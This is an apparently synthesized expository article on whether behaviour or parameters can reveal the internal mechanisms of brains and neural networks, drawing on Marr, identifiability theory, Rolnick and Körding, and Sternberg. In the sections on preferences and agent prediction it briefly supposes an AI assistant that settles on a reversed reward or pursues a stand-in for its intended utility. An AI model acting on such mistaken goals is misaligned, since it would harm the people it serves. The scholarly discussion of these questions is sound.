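# Inferring internal mechanisms from behaviour and from parameters in brains and neural networks

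## What is inferred, and from which data

To infer a mechanism is to work out from evidence which parts a system has inside and how they produce its behaviour. Psychologists and neuroscientists have long tried to do this for brains, and computer scientists now try to do it for artificial neural networks, in work called mechanistic interpretability. An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Its behaviour depends on numbers set by training, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that a programmer wrote. An engineer can look up every one of these numbers and still not know how the network does a given task. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that this problem is new to computer scientists but familiar to people who study minds.

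Behaviour is a system's observable outputs for given inputs, including their timing and any errors. Examples are a person naming a colour and a chatbot finishing a sentence. Mechanism is the parts inside the system, what each part does, and how the parts interact to produce the behaviour. Researchers have to choose what counts as a part, which could be a single neuron, a group of neurons or a whole region in a brain, and a single unit or a group of units in a neural network.

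Parameters and activations are easier to confuse. Parameters are the lasting quantities that set how a system responds. The textbook chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks* writes a network as y = f(x; θ), with input x, output y and parameters θ, whose values the network learns. In an artificial network, the parameters are mostly weights, which multiply the output of one unit on its way to the next. Their counterparts in the brain are the strengths of synapses (the junctions between neurons) and lasting properties of the cells themselves. Activations are the momentary values of a network's internal units for one input, and their counterpart in the brain is neural activity. A new input may change every activation without changing any weight. Because synapses keep changing as an animal learns, "lasting" in a brain means lasting compared with the response under study.

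### Two networks with the same answers

In this example, two tiny networks each have two inputs, x1 and x2, which are either 0 (off) or 1 (on). Each network also has two hidden units, h1 and h2, between the inputs and the output y. It should output 1 if exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise, a function called exclusive or.

- Network A: h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), y = h1 − 2h2
- Network B: h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), y = h1 + h2

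ReLU is short for rectified linear unit, which Kang, in *Deep feedforward networks*, defines as max{0, z}. It leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into 0, so ReLU(2) is 2 and ReLU(−1) is 0. With both inputs on, A has h1 = 2 and h2 = 1, and its output is 2 − 2 = 0. In B both differences are 0, so the output is 0 as well. The other cases work the same way:

| x1 | x2 | A: h1 | A: h2 | A: y | B: h1 | B: h2 | B: y |
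|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The outputs agree in all four rows, but the hidden values differ when only x2 is on and when both inputs are on. In A, h1 counts the inputs that are on, h2 comes on only when both are, and the output subtracts enough to bring a count of 2 back to 0. In B, each hidden unit comes on when one particular input is on without the other. O'Reilly's *Appendix A. Exercise Solutions*, a textbook answer key, gives exclusive or as "one and not the other, or the reverse", which is B, and also as "at least one, and not both", which is close to A, except that h1 counts to 2 where a logical "or" would stop at 1.

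### Marr's levels

The usual vocabulary for cases like this comes from vision research. Marr (1982) explained it using the example of a supermarket cash register in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of a book on vision.

The most abstract level of explanation covers what a cash register computes and why. The register adds, and Marr argued that this follows from the rules of shopping. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the total shouldn't depend on the order of the goods or on whether they are paid for in two piles, and a refund should cancel a purchase. These conditions define addition. Marr called this level the computational theory, and it is now known as the computational level. The algorithmic level covers how the register represents numbers and the steps it takes to reach the total, for instance adding Arabic digits from the right and carrying. The implementation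 level covers the hardware, which can vary. A child adding on paper may follow the same algorithm as the register's wires and transistors, and Marr mentions a tic-tac-toe machine that Hillis and Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set.

Marr held that the levels constrain each other only loosely. A machine that adds could use any of many algorithms, and each algorithm could run on many kinds of hardware. Networks A and B are the same at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level. If both run on the same laptop, they also share the same hardware.

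It is less obvious which level weights and units belong to. Ku and colleagues put them at the implementation level, as the network's version of neurons, but concede that algorithm and implementation are harder to tell apart in neural networks. An earlier version of the scheme, which has four levels, fits neural networks better (Marr, 1976, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*). Its third level is for committing an algorithm to particular mechanisms and its fourth is for realising those mechanisms in hardware, so the weights of A would be at the third level and the laptop's chip at the fourth.

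The choice of level also decides whether two systems count as having the same mechanism. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) examines networks that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. Researchers had disagreed about whether different networks learn the same solution, and the paper attributes much of the confusion to comparisons that ignored levels. The networks' circuits (the parts and connections that researchers think produce a behaviour) differ in detail, but according to the paper they share one abstract solution. Researchers who compare networks at different levels can therefore disagree about whether the solutions are the same and still be right about what they measured.

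### Outputs, internal activity and parameters

Researchers work from three kinds of data. One is outputs, which are all that outsiders can get for many leading language models because, as Ku and colleagues note, the developers keep the weights private. Mistakes are especially useful because they can reveal effects of training that a perfect score would hide. In a test that Ku and colleagues describe, GPT-4, a language model from 2023, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29, although counting to 29 is no harder. The likely reason is that "30" appears more often in text, and the model was trained to predict text. However, researchers can't tell from the errors alone which parts of the network are responsible for them.

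Internal activity means the firing of neurons in a brain or the activations in a neural network. A researcher can record this activity, or can intervene by changing it and observing the effect on the output. The difference matters because a unit whose activity tracks some feature of the input may play no role in the behaviour, and Ku and colleagues stress that finding such a pattern can't establish that it does. Neuroscientists can intervene with optogenetics, which uses light to control genetically targeted neurons. Network researchers can use activation patching, which replaces the activations at a chosen place in the network to test what that place does.

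Parameters are the third kind of data. For a network with public weights, they come as a complete file. Nobody has anything close to that for brains, since even a full connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, leaves out how each neuron turns its inputs into outputs. But the complete file doesn't explain much by itself. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) considers the most literal explanation of a network's output, a trace of the whole computation on a given input. Such a trace always exists and amounts to a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input, but it is typically a bad explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating. A trace of network B takes one line and explains it rather well, but a trace through billions of weights doesn't explain anything.

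Jonas and Kording (2017) had complete data of all three kinds about a single system. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, they applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer. They had the full wiring of its 3,510 transistors and a simulation that gave the state of every transistor while the chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall. When they removed transistors one at a time, 1,565 removals made no difference and 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the others stopped only one game, but those transistors are not specific to that game, since they carry out simple functions such as adding. The activity of a few transistors also varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none of the examples in the paper is directly related to that brightness.

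Engineers know how this chip works, so Jonas and Kording could compare their results with the actual mechanism. The standard analyses fell well short of it. That result is about the analyses. The data were useful, since the simulation required the wiring diagram. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a chip is not a brain, but if a method misses the design of a processor that students can learn, it's hard to see why anyone should trust it on a brain without further checks.

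### Identifiable and observationally equivalent

Sometimes more data of the same kind can't help at all. In an example from Fisher's *Statistical Identifiability*, the average of a measurement equals the difference between two unknown numbers, θ1 − θ2. If the average is 3, the numbers could be 5 and 2, or 10 and 7. A million more measurements would make the estimate of the average more precise but wouldn't help us choose between the pairs.

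The two pairs are observationally equivalent, which means that no observation of the allowed kind can distinguish them. The difference θ1 − θ2 is identifiable, meaning that the available data determine it uniquely under the stated assumptions, but neither θ1 nor θ2 is identifiable alone. *Identification* (Dufour and Hsiao, 2006) defines both terms formally, using F(y, θ) for the probability distribution of the data y when the parameters have the value θ. Two parameter values θ0 and θ* are observationally equivalent if F(y, θ0) = F(y, θ*) for almost all possible y. A quantity g(θ) is identifiable if it has the same value at any two observationally equivalent parameter values.

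Whether two networks can be distinguished depends on which inputs and measurements are allowed. In *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of how economists use these terms, Lewbel (2018) asks whether unlimited data of the type one has would determine the unknown. For someone who can only switch the inputs of A and B on or off and read y, the two networks are equivalent, however long the experiment runs. Inputs that are half on distinguish them, because with x1 = x2 = 0.5 network A outputs 1 and network B outputs 0. Reading the hidden units also distinguishes them, because with only x2 on, h1 is 1 in A and 0 in B.

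These tests can identify the system only if we already know that it is either A or B. Lewbel argues that identification always requires a model, meaning assumptions about how the data were generated, even in experiments. Without the assumption that there are only two candidates, other networks may fit the same observations. This is the general problem with inferring mechanism from behaviour.

Data that can't single out a mechanism may still exclude many, narrowing the possibilities to a set. Lewbel calls this set identification. The four outputs in the table exclude every purely linear network. Such a network computes w1x1 + w2x2 + b, where w1 and w2 are weights and b is a constant. The output is 0 when both inputs are off, so b = 0. It is 1 when only one input is on, so w1 = 1 and w2 = 1. With both inputs on, the network would then have to output 2, but the table has 0. The four outputs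 alone therefore prove that the network contains a nonlinear step.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, extend the idea of identifiability from parameters to explanations of neural networks. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets fixed standards of validity.

### What counts as success

A modest standard for an account of a mechanism is that it predicts responses to new inputs. Someone who knows that A counts and then subtracts can work out what it does when both inputs are half on, but someone who has only memorised the table can't. A more demanding standard is that the account predicts the effect of interventions, meaning the output after someone silences or changes a part. A and B respond differently to the loss of a hidden unit, so a correct account of one gives wrong predictions about the other.

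Méloux and colleagues point out that a pragmatist could accept several incompatible explanations as long as each one predicts the network's behaviour or helps people control it. That seems fine for engineering, but it is much less satisfying for anyone who wants to know which mechanism the system really has.

Another test of understanding is whether someone can repair or rebuild a part. Jonas and Kording take the repair version from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who held that understanding a system means being able to fix a broken one. In their own version, a scientist understands a brain region when they can describe its inputs, its outputs and the transformation between them accurately enough for a synthetic component to replace it. Marr had similarly written that if researchers really knew how vision works, they should be able to program it, and that finding neurons that respond to the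 sight of a hand had not enabled anyone to program a hand detector. He made the same criticism of his own early theory of the cerebellum, a brain structure involved in motor skills, because even if correct, it did not tell anyone how to program a mechanical arm.

However, an engineer who knows what a part does can build a working replacement and still be quite wrong about how the original did it. If A sits inside a larger machine that only ever sends it 0s and 1s, the machine will work exactly as before when B replaces A.

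## Why behaviour alone does not fix the mechanism

Networks A and B gave the same outputs on the four rows of the table only because every input was fully on or fully off. One test with half-on inputs tells them apart. Other pairs of networks give the same output for every possible input, so no test of their outputs can distinguish them.

### Agreement on the inputs tested

Even after the new test, B has rivals. Suppose an engineer adds three hidden units to B that together contribute this to the output:

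ReLU(x1 − 0.6) − 2ReLU(x1 − 0.7) + ReLU(x1 − 0.8)

The sum is 0 when x1 is at most 0.6 or at least 0.8, so the enlarged network matches B on all five tests so far. At x1 = 0.7 its output is 0.1 higher than B's. An observer who tries 0.7 will detect the difference, but the engineer can always put a narrower bump in some gap between the tests.

In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Edward Moore proved a general result of this kind for machines with a finite number of internal states. At each step the machine receives an input symbol and moves to a new state, and its output depends on the state it is in. The experimenter can send inputs and read outputs but can't observe the states. Moore showed that for any such machine and any finite experiment on it, there is a different machine that would have produced the same results, although some other experiment would tell the two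 apart.

Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour in every test an experimenter has run. Suppose a box has two buttons and a lamp, and the lamp is either unconnected or lights after one secret sequence of 20 presses. There are 2^20 such sequences, about a million. If an experimenter tries them all and the lamp stays dark, that rules out a 20-press code but not a 21-press one.

If two machines have at most n states each and start in known states, any difference in their behaviour must show up within the first 2n − 1 outputs for some choice of inputs. To see why, we can put the states of both machines together, at most 2n in total, and group them by their current output. We then split the groups by what the states do after one input, after two inputs, and so on. Once a round splits nothing, no later round will. Unless every output is identical, there are at least two groups at the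 start, and there can never be more than 2n, so the splitting ends after at most 2n − 2 inputs, when the experimenter has read 2n − 1 outputs. A 20-press lock needs 21 states to keep track of its progress, so someone who knows that the box has at most 20 can rule out such a lock without pressing anything.

This assumes that the experimenter can restart the box or has several copies. Moore also described a machine in which, for any two states, some experiment can tell them apart, but no single experiment reveals which state the machine started in. This happens because inputs change the machine's state. A test that separates one pair of starting states may send another pair to the same state, and no later test can then distinguish that pair. Anyone who studies an animal that learns from each trial has a similar problem.

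Given the limit on states, a finite experiment can establish everything the machine will do, but two machines within the limit can still behave identically while having different internal states.

### Agreement on every input

Two more networks show how this happens:

- Network C: h1 = ReLU(2x1 + 2x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), y = ½h1 − 2h2
- Network D: h = ReLU(x1 − x2), y = 2h − x1 + x2

D gives the same output as B for every pair of numbers, but computes it differently. B outputs the distance between the two inputs, |x1 − x2|, using two hidden units, one that is on when x1 is larger and one that is on when x2 is larger. D has only one hidden unit, h, along with direct links from the inputs to the output. It starts from x2 − x1 and corrects it when the sign is wrong. When x1 is larger, h equals x1 − x2, and the output is 2(x1 − x2) − x1 + x2, which simplifies to x1 − x2. When x2 is larger,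 h is 0 and the output is x2 − x1.

It would be hard to call these the same mechanism. Silencing h in D makes the output fall to −1 when only x1 is on, whereas silencing either unit in B never makes the output negative. An intervention can therefore distinguish two networks that no input can distinguish, although sometimes several candidate circuits fit the results of interventions as well. A network with feedback loops can likewise produce the same outputs as a loop-free copy, and some researchers use this fact in an argument about consciousness.

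C matches A, but differs from it in a much less interesting way. C is A with the incoming weights of h1 doubled and its outgoing weight halved. Doubling the input to a ReLU doubles its output, and the halved outgoing weight cancels this. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, call this operation scaling and prove that it preserves the outputs of a fully connected ReLU network, whichever unit it is applied to. Scaling multiplies a unit's incoming weights and its constant by any positive number c and divides its outgoing weights by c. The network's outputs stay the same because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) whenever c is positive. Every such network therefore has infinitely many exact equivalents.

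Their other operation, permutation, reorders the units in a layer along with all their weights. Swapping h1 and h2 in B changes only their order in the file. A layer of 10 units has 3,628,800 orderings, all with the same behaviour.

Most people would say that A and C share a mechanism, since h1 still counts the active inputs in C, only in steps of two. But their weights differ, so reading weights one at a time can mislead. A researcher who took large incoming weights as a sign of importance would wrongly rank h1 higher in C than in A. Some ReLU networks have no equivalents of the same architecture beyond those that scaling and permutation produce. Others have more, and Rolnick and Körding show that these are common enough to matter.

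### Pictures or descriptions in the mind

Psychologists argued about the same problem in the 1970s, over what happens when a person visualises something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* entry, the traditional explanation was that the mind or brain contains picture-like representations. A rival camp held that people store propositions, which are descriptions that can be true or false and aren't tied to any particular wording. In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, Anderson (1978) argued that behaviour could not settle the dispute, because an experiment always tests a representation together with the processes that use it. A theorist can replace one representation with another and still predict the same behaviour by changing the processes to compensate.

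His proof starts with any model that has three processes. Encoding, E, turns a stimulus into an internal representation. Transformation, T, turns one representation into another, and decoding, D, turns a representation into a response (this D is a process, and has nothing to do with network D). The rival model uses different representations, and a translation f pairs each old representation with exactly one new one. The inverse f⁻¹ translates back. The rival then works like this:

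1. It encodes the stimulus as f(I) wherever the original model would have I.
2. To transform f(I), it translates back to I, applies the old process to get T(I), and translates the result forward to f(T(I)). In symbols, T* = f·T·f⁻¹, read from right to left.
3. To respond, it translates back once more and applies the old decoding, so D* = D·f⁻¹.

Each state of the rival model is the translation of the matching state in the original, and the two models always give the same response. The proof requires that the new representation preserve every distinction the old one makes, and that some procedure can compute the translation, f, in both directions. Anderson thought that pictures and propositions met both conditions.

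Anderson used an experiment by Cooper and Shepard to answer the complaint that a model built to mimic another would always be absurdly roundabout. In the experiment, people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or a mirror image. In a picture model, the mind stores the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares, turns the grid in small steps until it is upright, and compares it with a stored letter. In a propositional model, the mind stores a list of line segments with their lengths and angles, plus the angle of the whole letter, and changes that last angle in small steps. Both models predict that people take longer to decide when the letter is tilted further. The propositional model can update the angle directly, without translating anything into a grid and back.

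Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem doesn't support Anderson's conclusions. He listed five fallacies, including the assumptions that an invertible function links the states of rival theories and that propositional models deserve equal credit just because they can account for data that support image models. He held that a difference in representation can change performance qualitatively. Zenon Pylyshyn, who himself favoured propositional models, objected in his 1979 reply, *Validating Computational Models*, that a model of the mind should match people in more than inputs and outputs. He thought a model must also explain the resources a process needs.

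The proof is weakest on timing. If one step of rotation takes 10 milliseconds and each translation into or out of a picture takes 20, a mimic that translates back and forth at every step needs 50 milliseconds per step. Its response times then climb five times as steeply with the tilt. Translating only at the start and the end would add just 40 milliseconds in total, but the mimic would then be rotating a picture in between and would no longer be a rival to the picture theory. Anderson allowed the mimic to run its parts faster, and said that nobody knew enough about the brain's hardware to rule this out. That was a fair answer in 1978, but it makes the indeterminacy depend partly on ignorance about neurons, and any firm limit on their speed would exclude some of the mimics.

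Anderson compared the dispute to the one between serial and parallel processing, where different models can predict the same response times. He recommended that psychologists build one complete model that fits the data. Evidence against that model would also count against all its equivalents. He accepted that physiological data could settle the dispute, but thought this unlikely.

### A machine that only looks things up

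In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine whose programmers had written down every sensible typed conversation up to an hour long. The machine searches this list for a conversation that begins exactly like the one so far, and types the next line. It would pass as an intelligent conversation partner for the whole hour, though it only looks up its replies. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing behind it. A machine could compute exclusive or in the same way, by looking up each answer in the four-row table.

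The obvious objection to such a machine is its size. Suppose each message to the machine has 100 characters, and that on average only two choices for each character keep the message sensible. There are then 2^100 possible first messages, or about 10^30. The machine needs an entry for each of these and for every pair of first and second messages. By the third message it needs 2^300 entries, about 2 × 10^90. Common estimates put the number of atoms in the observable universe at around 10^80, so the machine would need some 20 billion entries per atom.

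Block replied that the machine only has to be possible in principle, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence means. Someone who wants to know how an actual brain works can rule out the table because it is too large to fit inside a skull. Like Moore's limit on the number of states, this assumption about size excludes a mechanism that behaviour alone could not, but it doesn't help choose among the many compact mechanisms that remain.

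### Opposite goals, same choices

Behaviour alone also does not fix what a system is trying to do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as two hidden parts. A reward function R scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which includes all the person's biases and mistakes, turns those scores into a policy π = p(R), the rule for what the person does in each situation. The observer knows π completely, and so can predict every action, but also wants to know R.

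Someone who always picks tea over coffee may prefer tea and choose well, or prefer coffee and reliably choose the worst option. The same ambiguity exists for any policy π. Suppose a planner p turns a reward function R into π, and −p is the planner that does with R whatever p would do with −R. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so the opposite goals with the opposite planner give exactly the same behaviour. Any other reward function also fits π, since it can be paired with a planner that ignores its input and outputs π.

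A preference for simpler explanations gives a scientist little reason to reject the second story about tea. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A programmer can turn a program for (p, R) into one for (−p, −R) by adding an instruction that flips both signs. If the original program is a million characters long, the new one is only a few characters longer.

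Simplicity may even favour the wrong answers. A program for any pair that fits also gives a program for π, with one short extra step, so no such pair can be much simpler than π itself. Three rather empty pairs come close to that minimum:

- a person who values nothing, with a planner that just outputs π;
- a person who gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever π dictates and 0 otherwise, with a planner that takes the largest immediate reward;
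- the same pair with both signs flipped.

A believable account of a human would need much more detail, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price someone will pay for chocolate, and why the shift is smaller for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this detail makes the believable pair longer than the empty ones, but they present this claim as a conjecture.

The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the correct pair is a single character. The results hold only for "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as flipping a sign are short. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. Still, it would be strange for a theory of human preferences to depend on a language in which flipping a sign takes a long program.

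Flipping both signs resembles the scaling that turns A into C, with −1 as the factor. The change is harmless in C, but here an assistant that settles on −R will try to give people what they least want. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people do judge each other's preferences, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation or from favouring simple explanations. They hope that, with a few such assumptions about goals and rationality, data would be enough to infer people's preferences.

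### Predicting an agent in a new setting

Assumptions of this sort can at least narrow the range of predictions about what an agent will do next. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an AI system acts as if guided by an internal model of causes and effects, and that it takes the action with the highest expected utility according to that model. They also assume that observers can measure this utility, and that the AI is right about the effects of its actions in the familiar environment, a condition they call grounding.

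In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, to maximise the share of patients who do well. Then doctors start giving patients a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain value. Two internal models fit everything observers saw before the change, but they disagree about what comes after it:

| Internal model | Treatment 0 before | Treatment 1 before | Treatment 0 with the drug | Treatment 1 with the drug |
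|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Observers can't tell whether they have an AI with the first model, which will choose treatment 1 for patients on the drug, or one with the second, which will choose treatment 0.

They still have some information, because 40% of patients already had the blood pressure that the drug produces before the change, and the data cover those patients. All of them did well on treatment 1 and half did well on treatment 0. The outcomes for the other 60% are unknown. With the drug, treatment 1 must therefore score between 0.4 and 1, and treatment 0 between 0.2 and 0.8. Given the AI's data, the advantage of treatment 1 lies between 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Without any data, it could have been anywhere from −1 to 1.

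Observers can rule out an action exactly when its best case is worse than the worst case of some alternative. Here the ranges overlap, so observers can't rule out either treatment. If 95% of patients already had that blood pressure, each range would be only 0.05 wide, and observers could usually rule one out. Data from several environments also narrow the ranges.

Weaker assumptions widen the bounds. If the AI's beliefs can differ from the true probabilities by up to 0.1, on a standard measure of distance, the lower limit of −0.4 drops to about −0.55. If the AI pursues a stand-in for the measured utility, and the two agree at least 90% of the time when a patient does well, the limit is about −0.64. If the relation between the two is unknown, the limit returns to −1. It also returns to −1 if the AI knows that the environment has changed but nobody knows how. Bellot and colleagues prove that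 in that case no amount of past behaviour rules out any action.

### A world model in the choices

Assuming that an agent is good at many things gives a stronger result. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that acts to reach a given goal. A goal can have several parts in sequence, and the number of parts is its depth. The agent's failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.1, it succeeds at least 90% as often as the best agent on every goal up to depth n. The environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another, and its rules never change.

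Under these assumptions, anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its actions can work out the environment's rules. Suppose a lever opens a door with an unknown probability. An experimenter gives the agent a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can press a red button first and succeed if the lever opens the door at most six times in ten, or press a blue button first and succeed if the door opens seven times or more. A competent agent will press the button for the more likely outcome. The experimenter can then vary the threshold and estimate the probability from the point where the agent switches buttons, without using the lever.

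If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ is the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.1 when n is 51 and at most 0.05 when n is 201. When n is 2, the limit is 0.71, which is too large to be useful. If δ rises to 0.5, so that the agent may succeed only half as often as the best possible agent, the limit for n = 51 rises only to about 0.14. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an agent that cares only about the next step give no information about the probabilities, even if the agent is perfect.

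They also tested a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error was still low and shrank as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the theorem to agents that can't observe their whole environment, and shows that goals with just two alternatives are enough.

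Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. Their proof therefore doesn't show that such an agent has a part inside that simulates the world. A table in Block's style, listing the right action for every goal and history, would meet their definition of a competent agent. An experimenter could recover the door's probability from it in the same way, although no part of the table represents the door. The theorem determines some of the information that a mechanism must carry, but not how the mechanism is organised.

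### Weights from outputs

Outputs can reveal nearly everything about one family of systems, ReLU networks. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning its output changes at a constant rate until a hidden unit switches on or off, and then the rate changes. Rolnick and Körding use these changes in rate to recover the weights.

Network A is small enough to analyse by hand. As x1 increases with x2 held at 0, the output stays at 0 until x1 = 0, rises with slope 1 until x1 = 1, and then falls with slope −1. Repeating this for other values of x2 shows that the bends lie along two straight lines, x1 + x2 = 0 and x1 + x2 = 1. Each line is the boundary where one hidden unit switches, so there are two units, and each line's equation gives that unit's incoming weights up to a scale factor. The slope changes by +1 at the first line and by −2 at the second, which gives the product of incoming and outgoing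 weight for each unit. The separate weights can't be identified, because different pairs of weights give the same product. For h1, the product is 1 × 1 in A and 2 × ½ in C.

In deeper networks, the boundary of a later unit bends where it crosses the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer, and the weight between the two units can be calculated from the size of the bend. Rolnick and Körding prove that this method recovers the number of layers and units, and the weights of every hidden layer, up to scaling and permutation. In their experiments, it recovered the first layer of networks with up to four layers, including some trained to recognise handwritten digits. It also recovered the second layer of two-layer networks, though it sometimes missed a small fraction of the weights.

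Some of those weights cannot be recovered from outputs by any method. If one unit is always off when another is on, the weight between them never affects the output, so changing it slightly would make no observable difference. The proof also requires that the experimenter can choose the inputs and see the exact outputs, and a designer can defeat the algorithm by adding noise. The network must consist of fully connected layers of ReLUs, and the boundaries of every two connected units must cross. According to *Reverse Engineering Deep ReLU Networks An Optimization-based Algorithm* (2023), a method by Carlini and colleagues needs fewer queries but requires knowing the architecture in advance.

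Finally, the theorem excludes a set of exceptional networks that random weights would almost never produce. B is one of them. Both of its hidden units switch along the line x1 = x2, so the output has a single crease, and an algorithm that counts one unit per crease will miss one of them. D has a single hidden unit, but it also has direct links from input to output, which the theorem doesn't cover, although Rolnick and Körding sketch an extension that would. Two engineers who see the same outputs can therefore reach different conclusions. An engineer who is sure that there are no direct links has to conclude from the crease that the network has at least two hidden units. Another, who allows direct links but is sure that no two units share a boundary, will settle on D or its mirror image, which tests x2 − x1 instead.

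## Response times and models fitted to choices

Rolnick and Körding could recover a network's weights because they could send it any input and read the exact output. People are harder to test because they tire and learn during an experiment. On easy tasks they are also nearly always right, so their answers carry little information. But every answer takes time, and since the 1860s psychologists have used response times to work out which steps come between a question and its answer.

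### Subtraction and additive factors

In *The speed of mental processes* (1868), the Dutch physiologist Donders compared how long people take on tasks that differ by one mental step. Suppose someone takes 200 milliseconds (ms) to press a key whenever a light comes on, 240 ms when they have to press for a red light and ignore a green one, and 290 ms when each colour has its own key. By Donders's logic, telling the colours apart takes 40 ms and choosing a key takes another 50 ms.

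The subtraction is valid only if the harder task adds a stage and leaves the others unchanged. This assumption, known as pure insertion, can easily fail. Someone who will make the same movement for every light can prepare it in advance. If doubt about the colour makes the movement 20 ms slower, then telling the colours apart took only 20 ms, and the other 20 ms came from the movement stage, which both tasks include. Average response times cannot distinguish this from a case where telling the colours apart accounts for the whole difference.

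In 1969 the American psychologist Saul Sternberg proposed a method in which experimenters change how long existing stages take, without adding or removing any. They might slow the recognition of a digit by blurring it, and slow the search through memory by giving people more items to remember. Suppose a response takes 470 ms with a clear digit and two items in memory, blurring the digit adds 60 ms, and two more items add 76 ms. If the two changes affect separate stages that follow one another, making both should give 470 + 60 + 76 = 606 ms. If people take 650 ms instead, the two factors interact, and experimenters using Sternberg's method would take this as a sign that both factors affect the same stage.

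According to *Small is beautiful*, a defence of experiments with few participants, this additive-factors method requires each stage to start only after the one before it has finished. In McClelland's cascade model, by contrast, a stage passes partial results to the next before it finishes. In Schweickert's networks, some stages run side by side, and the effects of factors that influence different stages add up only if both stages lie on a critical path, a chain of stages that determines when the whole task ends. If two stages run side by side and take 200 and 100 ms, slowing the shorter one by 50 ms doesn't delay the response.

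A small experiment can also easily miss an interaction. Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, notes that many studies reported additive effects but some may have had too little statistical power to detect an interaction.

### Scanning a list in memory

The best-known inference from response times is about how people search a list they have just memorised. In *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, Sternberg (1966) showed eight students lists of one to six digits, each digit for 1.2 seconds. Two seconds after the list ended, the students got a warning signal and then a test digit. They pulled one lever if the test digit had been in the list and another if it hadn't, as fast as they could without making many mistakes. They pulled the wrong lever on only 1.3% of the test trials.

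The average response time rose by 37.9 ms for each extra digit in the list, and a straight line accounted for 99.4% of the variance in the averages. Extended back to an empty list, the line gave 397 ms, which Sternberg took as the time for everything that doesn't depend on the list, such as seeing the test digit and moving the hand. In a second experiment, six students used the same list for 120 test trials in a row, after 60 practice trials. The slope was 38.3 ms, so practice with a list hadn't made the search faster. A later review by Sternberg, cited in Corbin and Marquer's *Effect of a simple experimental control* (2008), puts the slope at 35 to 45 ms.

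Sternberg inferred that people compare the test digit with the memorised digits one at a time, at 25 to 30 digits per second, about four times as fast as people can say digits silently to themselves. The students reported silently rehearsing the list, but Sternberg concluded that rehearsal was a separate process that kept the list in memory.

More surprisingly, Sternberg inferred that the search is exhaustive, meaning that it goes through the whole list even after finding a match. With six digits in the list, a "no" requires six comparisons. If the search stopped at a match, a "yes" would need 3.5 on average, or (s + 1)/2 for a list of s digits, and the line for "yes" would be half as steep as the line for "no". But the two slopes were about the same. This agreement partly depends on how one treats the shortest lists. In the first experiment the slopes differed by 9.6 ms over all list lengths,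 mainly because "yes" was 50 ms faster than "no" for lists of one digit. For lists of two to six digits the difference was only 3.1 ms, with a standard error of 3.2. The second experiment had no such exception.

Sternberg pointed out that an exhaustive search could be faster than one that stops at a match if checking for a match took a long time. If the check takes 100 ms and has to interrupt the search, scanning six digits at 38 ms each and checking once takes 6 × 38 + 100 = 328 ms. Checking after every digit takes 138 ms per digit, so even a match at the third digit would take 414 ms.

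### A parallel process with the same times

A serial process handles one item at a time, and a parallel process works on several at once. Sternberg knew that parallel comparisons might also take longer for longer lists, because the response has to wait for the slowest comparison. He ruled out parallel processes in which the comparisons are independent and adding items doesn't slow any of them down, because their response times must rise less and less steeply as the list grows. If each comparison takes an exponentially distributed time with a mean of 38 ms, the slowest of two takes 57 ms on average and the slowest of six takes 93 ms, while a serial search of six takes 228 ms.

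That leaves parallel processes with limited capacity, where each item gets less of that capacity as the number of items grows. At least one such process can't be distinguished from a serial search by its total time, however many trials there are.

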